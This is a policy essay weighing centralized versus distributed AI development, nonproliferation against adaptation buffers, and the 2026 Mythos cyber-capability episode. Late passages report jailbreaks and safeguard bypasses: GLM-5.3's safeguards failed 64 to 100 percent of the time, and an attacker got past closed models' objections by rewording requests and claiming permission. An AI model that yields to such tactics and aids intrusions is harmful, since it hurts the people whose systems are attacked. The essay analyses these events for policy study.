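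The effect of a single project on power is easier to predict. The project would have no Western competitors with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also grow closer to the US government, making the two less separate as centres of power. If insiders secretly made the AI loyal to themselves, fewer independent experts would be able to notice.

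A well-designed project could have safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought points out that these safeguards would be a matter of policy, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell good products to survive. A project that had become enormously powerful could drop its safeguards.

The note's best guess, though a very uncertain one, is that centralizing is "probably net bad" because of concentrated power. The note also puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could accept everything else in the note and still want a single project if they thought it would be much safer.

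The authors think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For instance, several companies might need a central body's approval before training much more capable AI. Or a central project might do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. In January 2026 Forethought followed this up with *The International AGI Project Series*, a set of papers and notes on whether governments should build AGI together.

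### An illustrative comparison

Forethought did not model the trade-off between these risks, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them. "Other catastrophes" means misuse and loss of control, and the calculation assumes a world can suffer one of those or an entrenched tyranny, but not both.

| | Without central control | With central control |
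|---|---|---|
| Chance of other catastrophes | 20% | 8% |
| Chance of entrenched tyranny | 5% | 20% |
| Expected harm if tyranny is equally bad | 25 | 28 |
| Expected harm if tyranny is half as bad | 22.5 | 18 |

Central control lowers the risk of the other catastrophes by 12 percentage points but raises the risk of tyranny by 15. It is therefore the better option only if tyranny is less than 80 percent (12/15) as bad as the other catastrophes.

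People reasonably disagree about that figure. The subjects of a tyranny are alive and may one day overthrow it, which suggests a number below 100 percent. But a regime that tortured people and never fell might be worse than extinction.

The estimates of what control would achieve matter just as much. If good safeguards kept the chance of tyranny down to 12 percent, central control would be the better choice even if tyranny were as bad as the other catastrophes, with a combined risk of 20 percent rather than 25. If instead Kokotajlo is right about secretive projects, and control only cut the chance of other catastrophes from 20 to 17 percent, it would be the worse choice unless tyranny were less than a fifth as bad as they are. Two people who fear dictatorship equally can therefore disagree about a licensing board because only one of them expects it to work.

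### American access restrictions in 2026

In 2026 the US government began to control access to frontier models, mostly by improvising. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, the company at first let only selected firms use it, so that they could repair their own systems. When Anthropic wanted to give more firms access, the White House blocked it. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mention reports that officials gave a shortage of computing power as one important reason. They also discuss the reversals that followed.

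On June 2 the administration published Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. The order started a voluntary process in which developers show the government their models before release, and the government screens selected models for up to 30 days. The National Security Agency decides which models belong in the process.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. On June 12, according to the Stimson Center, Amazon warned senior White House officials that the safeguards could be bypassed. The White House responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic found the rule so complicated to follow that it withdrew both models from everyone. The administration also held back OpenAI's newest model. At the end of June it lifted the restrictions on both companies.

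A few officials took a leading product off the market within three days of its release, over a weakness that Anthropic said many openly available models shared. Leicht and Phillips-Robins complain that the standards were unknown and the legal authority was contested, and they suspect that a company's relations with the government mattered about as much as safety. The controls also came after a public quarrel over the military use of Claude, which made people wonder whether officials were punishing Anthropic, though the timing alone can't confirm that.

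These events are good evidence that control can pass quickly to a few people, but much weaker evidence that those people will keep it, since the export controls lasted less than three weeks.

Anthropic's conduct shows that a company can also misuse control over access. Anthropic set Fable 5 to pass risky requests to a weaker model and notify the user, but users got no notice when their requests looked like attempts to train another model on its answers. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible two days after the release.

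### Leicht's case for dividing state control

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects this kind of control to keep growing. States have long taken charge of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, such as tanks and missiles, and he thinks the security risks of AI are real enough that they will do so again. He expects this to happen through a series of alarming incidents rather than a sudden nationalization. Each incident will lead to an excessive restriction, which officials will then soften but not fully remove. In time, he expects, developers will have to ask permission before releasing a model, and cloud companies before hosting one.

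He also thinks such a lockdown could be stable. The printing press spread because no ruler was powerful enough to stop it, and governments later failed to contain strong encryption because it was too hard to track down. AI, however, depends on expensive chips and data centres, which a state can find and control. Whoever has the best AI can also use it to watch for rival projects, track the chips and stay ahead, while the owner of a printing press had no comparable way to stop other people from printing.

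This strengthens Howard's argument at its weakest point, which is that leaked models don't disperse much power if the leader always has something better and can see who is using the leaks. But the mechanism works best inside one country. The US government can inspect a data centre in Texas, but it would need China's consent or a war to inspect one in China.

Leicht thinks some state control is unavoidable, so he wants to divide it. He would keep civilian bodies involved, especially the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models. He warns that once the important facts are classified, intelligence agencies can say that only they know enough to decide. He also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and an investigator that could demand evidence but not regulate, modelled on the US agency that looks into plane crashes. He would keep some of the expertise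 outside government, with third-party evaluators.

Forethought is less fatalistic. It expects the government to be heavily involved in AGI but thinks the government could work through contracts and partnerships with several companies. Leicht's plan is compatible with this. But having several companies offers less protection against concentrated power if they all depend on the goodwill of the same president.

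Leicht thinks many officials would be glad to share the job of governing AI, and his proposals give them a way to do so. He admits that the proposals would not stop a government determined to get around them. This is a serious weakness, because such a government is the most likely to turn control of AI into a lasting tyranny. This weakness is also why he wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, even if haste makes it somewhat worse. He fears that lawmakers who wait for a crisis will give the executive more power, as they did with the PATRIOT Act.

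## Why lasting nonproliferation of AI is said to fail

Someone who fears concentrated power might still accept a good deal of it to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes an unusually clear case for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think the great powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project if it looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorists and small rogue states are less predictable, so the three want to limit what such groups can get hold of, as governments already do with fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

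### The proposal

Their plan has three parts. One is compute security, which means controlling the specialized chips that train and run AI. They want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence identifying the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check. A chip could also estimate its location by timing signals from several landmarks, and switch itself off if smugglers had taken it to a forbidden country. Chips suit these controls because officials can count them, and because a model's scores on standard tests closely track the computing power used to train it.

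Information security means protecting a model's weights (its learned parameters) and the research behind it. These writers want companies to keep out terrorists and ideological insiders, but think it implausible that companies could keep out a superpower's spies. Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and expelling them would do more harm than good. These writers also want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, since nobody can take weights back once they are public.

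AI safeguards apply to models that the public can use. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that real virologists could still get help. Governments would test these safeguards but would not require developers to have a licence. Best practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to follow it, so the three prefer to make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse.

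Hendrycks and colleagues think preventing proliferation will realistically take several lines of defence. They expect the safeguards on public models to make up for one another's weaknesses, since a request that gets past one filter may fail at the next. The three pillars mostly block different routes, so they can't back one another up in the same way. Someone can train a dangerous model, steal or download one, or trick a company's service into helping, and needs only one of these to work.

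### Toner's objection

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, breaks the case for this kind of regime into five steps:

1. AI is getting better at many things, including coding and scientific research.
2. At some point it could make it much easier to attack vital infrastructure or release a new bioweapon.
3. There are enough malicious people in the world that some of them will try.
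4. Society can't reliably stop them at present, and one success could kill thousands or millions.
5. Only strict nonproliferation can manage this risk.

She accepts the first four steps and thinks the fifth is probably wrong, because seriously attempting it would damage freedom and still not work. She also criticizes supporters of open models who make the same complaint but stop there, since that does nothing about the danger in the first four steps.

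Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy aim. A frontier target is tied to the most advanced systems at a given time, while a fixed-capability target is tied to one level of ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox in a garage, whatever that ability costs. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, but once someone reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Preventing terrorism is a fixed-capability aim, because an engineered virus will be just as deadly when the AI that helped design it is years out of date.

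This is why she rejects the comparison with uranium. She imagines a world where building a small nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first governments could watch the mines and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The monitoring would become more invasive and less effective each year. She thinks AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology never did.

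Her argument leaves room for some of the same tools. Export controls can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. She also finds the chip-location features promising as a way for the United States and China to check that both are keeping an agreement. She says explicitly that none of this is about AI takeover. People have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines smarter than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work there. A reader who mainly fears takeover could therefore agree with her entirely and still want tight control of frontier AI.

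### How quickly the cost falls

Toner's argument can be put into numbers. Suppose a capability first costs *C* dollars to train and the cost falls *r*-fold every year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*r*^*t*. It comes within a budget *b* when

*t* = ln(*C*/*b*) / ln(*r*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the capability first costs $100 million and the buyer has $10,000, the cost has to fall 10,000-fold. That takes about 8.4 years if *r* is 3, and 4 years if *r* is 10.

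Estimates of *r* vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly 3 to 4, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses newer models and estimates 16 to 60, though its overall forecast for the following year is about 20.

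In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. His best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence shoddy. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used, and one method can produce absurd results when two similar models come out a month apart. The estimates measure computing power, and chips are also getting cheaper, so the cost in dollars should fall somewhat faster.

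The cost of training a model is easy to confuse with the cost of running one that already exists. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the running cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured a similar cost and found a fall of 5- to 10-fold. These figures matter to somebody who has already downloaded a model, but they can't show when a poor group could train its own. Toner blurs the two costs a little. Her chart shows training costs, but her example is that a task which needs a world-class cluster can often *run* on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

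| Yearly fall in training cost (*r*) | Years from $100 million to $10,000 | Years from $100 million to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The last column is probably the more important one. A terrorist doesn't have to train anything if a company with $10 million is willing to train the model and publish the weights. The wait therefore depends on the budget of the poorest competent developer who would release the model, and the middle estimates put it at a year or two. In practice it has been shorter. Epoch AI estimates that the average lag of open models has been four months since January 2026.

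The formula favours Toner by assuming that *r* is the same for everybody, when some improvements help large projects more than small ones. Epoch AI cites an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If much of the progress is like this, someone with $10,000 gains less from it than a rich company does, and the times in the left-hand column are too short. The right-hand column is less affected because its budgets are closer together.

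### Where enforcement would stop

The falling cost also affects how much force a government would need. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts people because of harms that officials anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated them.
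- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention can be extraordinary without all three marks, but each one it has calls for a stronger justification. The export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 had all three. The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* clearly has the first two, but it could avoid the third, because a legislature could pass most of it in the ordinary way and an existing agency could run the chip licences.

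Kapoor and Narayanan predict that enforcement will escalate. They consider testing before release and chip export controls fairly mild, but think these delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. A government determined to delay it longer would have to restrict open-weight models, and then even paid access to capable closed ones. That would require licences, and perhaps official control over what researchers may publish. They therefore challenge anyone who wants extraordinary measures to say where they would stop: for example, whether they would ban open models, require approval for every release, or prevent AI researchers from moving abroad.

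Some of their historical examples are less alarming than they intend, because the government went too far and then retreated. In 1995 Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some, until court rulings and executive decisions undid the restrictions. Dynamite is their better example, because the terrorism that followed its invention led to a lasting expansion of surveillance.

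Hendrycks and colleagues also have an answer to the challenge, because a ban on publishing expert-level virologist models is a fairly precise line. But the line is set at a fixed level of capability, so even if the rule stays unchanged, the ability to break it can spread from a few companies to thousands of small groups, and then to anyone with a good computer. A government could promise never to extend the rule and still end up searching homes to enforce it.

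A supporter could reply by letting the rule expire, say when training such a model costs less than $1 million. From a starting cost of $100 million, that would take about four years if *r* is 3 and two years if *r* is 10. This seems to me a good answer to Kapoor and Narayanan, but it gives up on lasting nonproliferation.

### Slowing the spread

The strongest reply to Toner is that *r*, the rate at which costs fall, isn't fixed. Costs fall partly because weaker companies learn from stronger ones, and governments might be able to interfere with that learning.

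Followers learn partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In an early demonstration, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 percent of the computing power. Estimates of *r* usually leave out the teacher's training, so some of the measured progress depends on access to a teacher. If the leading companies withheld their best models, their followers would lose that help.

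In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, which is not enough to close a tenfold gap. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill, which is worrying because helping with a weapon is a narrow skill. But distilled models often do badly at recalling facts, which a biologist needs to do, and a teacher model with good safeguards would refuse to produce the most dangerous training data.

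Stopping distillation looks hard. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. A company would struggle to notice 5,000 answers among all the answers it gives ordinary customers. Larger operations are easier to spot. Ho says the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Claude.

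Diplomacy hasn't achieved much so far. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic takes a view close to Washington's and has asked for tighter export controls. Anthropic competes with the companies it is accusing, so it has a commercial interest in how much distillation is thought to matter.

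Chip controls have had a clearer effect, at least at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But some chips still get past the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. And a lead in chips doesn't guarantee a lasting lead in models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, though benchmarks may not measure the capabilities he meant.

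The formula gives a rough estimate of how long these measures would delay a capability if they worked. Suppose chip controls made computing power ten times more expensive for everyone outside the approved group, and ending distillation raised their costs another fivefold. Together these would delay a capability by about 1.7 years if *r* is 10, or 3.6 years if *r* is 3. Keeping research secret might cause a longer delay, because it could reduce *r*. If *r* fell from 10 to 5, the cost would take 5.7 years instead of 4 to fall from $100 million to $10,000. Delays like these could save many lives, but people outside the group would still eventually get the capability.

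### Defenders with better models

Toner has heard people argue that the frontier is the right target, because defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. For instance, biologists with a better AI could develop vaccines against viruses that a weaker AI had helped to design. She thinks this will work to some extent in some cases.

Software is the most promising case. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding security flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download. These tools have mainly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. But someone has to install each fix, and hospitals, schools and small government agencies often lack the staff. Defenses take even longer to deploy in biology. A model may design a vaccine in a day, but people will still have to test it, manufacture it and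 persuade the public to take it while the virus spreads.

A better model gives defenders a head start, and how much that helps depends on what they have already prepared. Toner therefore treats the head start as one part of adaptation, not as a reason to restrict access permanently. The head start also complicates the case for nonproliferation, because a rule that limits the best models to a small approved group may keep them from hospitals as well as terrorists.

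### What one prevented attack is worth

A supporter of nonproliferation can accept nearly all of these arguments and still say that controls that sometimes fail are better than none. If one engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, preventing a single attack would justify the cost of many inspectors.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 malicious people could obtain a sufficiently capable model, and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of carrying out a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then about 63 percent. A nonproliferation regime that kept the model from 900 of them would cut that to about 10 percent. Over ten years, however, the chance of at least one attack by the remaining 100 would reach about 63 percent. Their number would probably also grow, because the model would keep getting cheaper.

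An imperfect regime can therefore be well worth its drawbacks for a few years, provided that people use those years to make attacks less deadly. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run. They worry that a society relying on a single chokepoint will neglect its other defences, so that one breakthrough in cheap training causes far more damage. That is possible, but they also give another reason for the neglect. They say the US government has done little about resilience because it is bad at work that requires many agencies to cooperate. That weakness would remain without a nonproliferation regime.

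The hardest case for Toner is an attack with no good defence, like the "dominant" recipes for ruin that Nielsen describes. Extra years to prepare are of little use against such an attack, and someone who expects one might accept very invasive controls for as long as they work. Her argument shows that those controls would become steadily harder to maintain, but not that adaptation would succeed, which she doesn't claim. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and the possibility of losing control of superintelligence, she doesn't much like humanity's chances under her own strategy.

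If AI advances quickly, it also matters less whether nonproliferation can last. When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, she finds that many are at least as worried about takeover as about terrorists. They expect AI to advance so quickly that the restrictions would be needed only briefly. They want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models, and let defenders prepare before attackers catch up. Toner says this is not so different from her own view, and that they would be more credible if they argued for it openly.

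## Using the time before a dangerous capability spreads

A delay of a year or two protects people only if they use it well, and Toner's proposal is mostly about how to do that. She calls the available time an adaptation buffer and wants society to treat it as a deadline.

### What starts and ends the buffer

An adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly forecast that AI will soon have a particular dangerous ability. It ends when that ability is widely available. Each ability has its own buffer, so several can overlap.

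Toner thinks the buffer begins once we know what malicious people will soon be able to do, which can be before anyone has built the capability. She cites a safety report in which OpenAI judged its models to be close to giving novices meaningful help in making known pathogens, and she concluded in 2025 that the buffer for this capability had already begun. Cognitive Revolution counts from the first demonstration, which in practice is often when most people start paying attention.

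People can lengthen a buffer by starting it earlier or ending it later. Better forecasts start it earlier, which is why Toner likes uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon. Holding back a release ends it later. Toner points out that this already happens by default, because companies keep their best models private and comparable open models appear only after a lag.

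Forecasting how fast AI capabilities will improve is hard. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models substantially exceeded even that trend.

Toner can support a limited delay without committing to indefinite nonproliferation. Falling costs make a permanent restriction ever harder to enforce, but a short delay has to hold only while just a few rich developers can build the model. The delay can end once the defences are ready, even if nobody can prove that the model is safe. This helps officials decide when to end it, though somebody still has to judge whether the defences are good enough, and an official who dislikes open models could always ask for another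 defence.

### Where people can intervene

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort what people might do during a buffer. It divides the path from a new AI capability to serious damage into five steps and names a kind of intervention that comes just before each one. The table applies this scheme to a terrorist attack on a power grid, using mostly the paper's examples.

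| Step | What happens | Intervention before it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that is good at hacking | Development | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Many people get access to it | Diffusion | Release it in stages |
| Use | Terrorists use it to attack the grid | Avoidance | Help other countries track and prosecute them |
| Initial harm | The power goes out | Defence | Find and fix flaws in the grid's software |
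| Impact | Hospitals can't treat patients | Remedy | Install backup power and practise restarting the grid |

Bernardi and colleagues reserve the word "adaptation" for avoidance, defence and remedy, which take the spread of the capability as given. In their terms, delaying a release is a diffusion measure that gives people more time to adapt but can't replace adaptation.

Remedies depend least on guessing the attacker's method. A hospital generator works whether a storm or a hack cut the power, even if the hack used a kind of flaw that nobody expected the next model to find. Remedies are easy to neglect because planning them means assuming that an attack has succeeded.

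The scheme is less convincing for loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues imagine institutions gradually handing important decisions to AI because doing so seems more efficient. They propose avoiding this by limiting automation in high-stakes work, defending against it by requiring human approval, and remedying it by having government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. That remedy assumes the agencies still have the power to remove them. Toner leaves takeover out of her argument, so she avoids this problem.

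### How long a delay needs to be

Suppose that a dangerous capability will spread 12 months after people forecast it, and that the necessary defences will take 18 months. Society is then exposed for 6 months. If *S* is the time until the capability spreads, *D* the time the defences take and *d* the length of any delay, all in months, the exposure is

*D* − (*S* + *d*)

or zero if that number is negative.

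| Delay of release | Capability spreads after | Defences ready after | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 15 months | 18 months | 3 months |
| 9 months | 21 months | 18 months | None |

A 9-month delay closes the gap with three months to spare. A 3-month delay doesn't close it, but it halves the time in which attackers have the advantage, which could still prevent a lot of harm. A forecast that came six months earlier would also close the gap, without delaying a model, provided that people started work as soon as they heard it. If they waited until just before the release, neither the forecast nor the delay would help.

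The example assumes that a delay slows only attackers, but a hospital or a volunteer programmer may want the same model to look for weaknesses in their own software. Suppose that each month of delay sets the defences back by half a month. The 9-month delay then leaves 1.5 months of exposure, and closing the gap would take 12 months of delay. If each month of delay sets the defences back by a whole month, no delay is long enough to close the gap.

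So a good delay has to be lopsided, with defenders getting the model well before everyone else does. Anthropic tried this in 2026.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave selected firms a version of Mythos called Claude Mythos Preview. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* mentions a flaw the model found that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs.

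The first results came in May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

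Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which often depend on volunteers. These figures cover flaws that the model or human reviewers rated high or critical, except that the second and third rows include everything the model first rated that way.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
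| Checked by human experts | 1,752 |
| Real flaws, of any severity | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the experts also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 include some unchecked reports, because some maintainers had asked for them. The number of fixes is low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. But several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Companies repairing their own code did better. Using a weaker model, customers of a new Anthropic security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

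Anthropic has an interest in making its model look important, but outside data also show a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed. In May the number was more than three and a half times the 2025 baseline.

It is less clear that this jump required Mythos. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working way to attack it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at building exploits. Earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and the spike may owe a lot to Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools they already had.

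This helps the case for a limited delay, because defenders can do much of their work with models that find flaws, while attackers also need a working exploit. Anthropic withheld the model that was unusually good at exploits, and defenders outside the project still had decent tools for finding flaws. This also suggests that much of the search for flaws could have started months earlier if somebody had paid for it.

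### How quickly open models caught up

In cybersecurity, the buffer ends roughly when a comparable open-weight model appears, because people can then run it without supervision. Estimates of how long that takes differ partly because they measure different things.

In April, Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open developers needed 6 to 18 months to reproduce a capability after a closed lab had it. He called the delay a blessing. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is for general ability, so the lag in hacking may be different.

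UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested hacking directly. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. UK AISI warns that its simulations have no active defenders, and that catching up with these older models doesn't mean open developers will match the larger jump in capability that came with Mythos.

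The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2 as probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July, UK and US government testers examined another Chinese open model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build an exploit for a known flaw. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

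The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said the model was so good at hacking that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, who thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

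Toner's argument supports such a delay, but Z.ai used the delay mainly for the wrong steps. Fixing one serious flaw takes about two weeks, so a delay of that length gave defenders little extra time. Safeguards also give little protection on an open model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

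Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. They say that GLM-5.3 resembles Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits on its own, and that the models they had warned about "have now arrived". If so, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos appeared less than five months after Mythos was announced, a little sooner than Stamos expected. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index of many hacking tests and finds that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos existed, so GLM-5.3 may have crossed the important threshold without being as good as Mythos.

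Wide availability also depends on the cost of running the model. In April, Lambert guessed that a model the size of Mythos would need about a hundred advanced chips, at $10,000 a day, and that this would keep it from most criminals. Cost has proved a weaker barrier than he hoped, at least for some attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) got GLM-5.3 to build a serious attack on Firefox users with about $1,000 of computing.

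Their experiment also showed a problem with fixing flaws quickly. Mozilla publishes its security fixes before it ships them to users, and in that interval GLM-5.3 could work out the flaw from the fix. It did this for six recent versions of Firefox. Users could have lost files and saved passwords just by loading a malicious page. A project that publishes hundreds of fixes therefore gives attackers hundreds of hints, each useful until people install the fix. Defenders need to get fixes installed sooner as well as write them faster.

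### The damage so far

For about a month after Z.ai released the weights, very little seemed to happen. In early October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but saw them as an existing problem speeding up.

A rush of serious flaws followed, which some people called Black October. The best known were in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Security researchers had reported two critical flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers shipped fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation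 and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. This is encouraging evidence for adaptation under pressure. Some website owners also protected themselves before the fix arrived, but they had to turn visitors away. Unlike a news site, an emergency service can't do that for a day. Closed models helped the researchers find these flaws, so the case doesn't show what happens when criminals use open models.

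In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) went back to his claim at the end of October and largely stood by it, but said he was nervous. He now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period in which the whole software industry has to change how it works. He also noted a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considered the cryptocurrency industry a poor guide because hackers have been robbing it for years.

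Other damage had little to do with the most advanced models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models from late 2025. He was careless, and edited his résumé on the server he was attacking from. The models flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got around their objections by rewording the requests and insisting that he had permission. Uren thinks a free model could now give him the same help, and concludes that governments should prepare for everyone to have something as good as Mythos on a desktop computer.

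Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists more ambitious attacks. In August, for example, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, uses the list to call for more spending on offence and defence.

Open models have helped defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted there, Papadatos, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both can be right, because most hospitals lack programmers like Hugging Face's, who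 can set up a new model during an attack.

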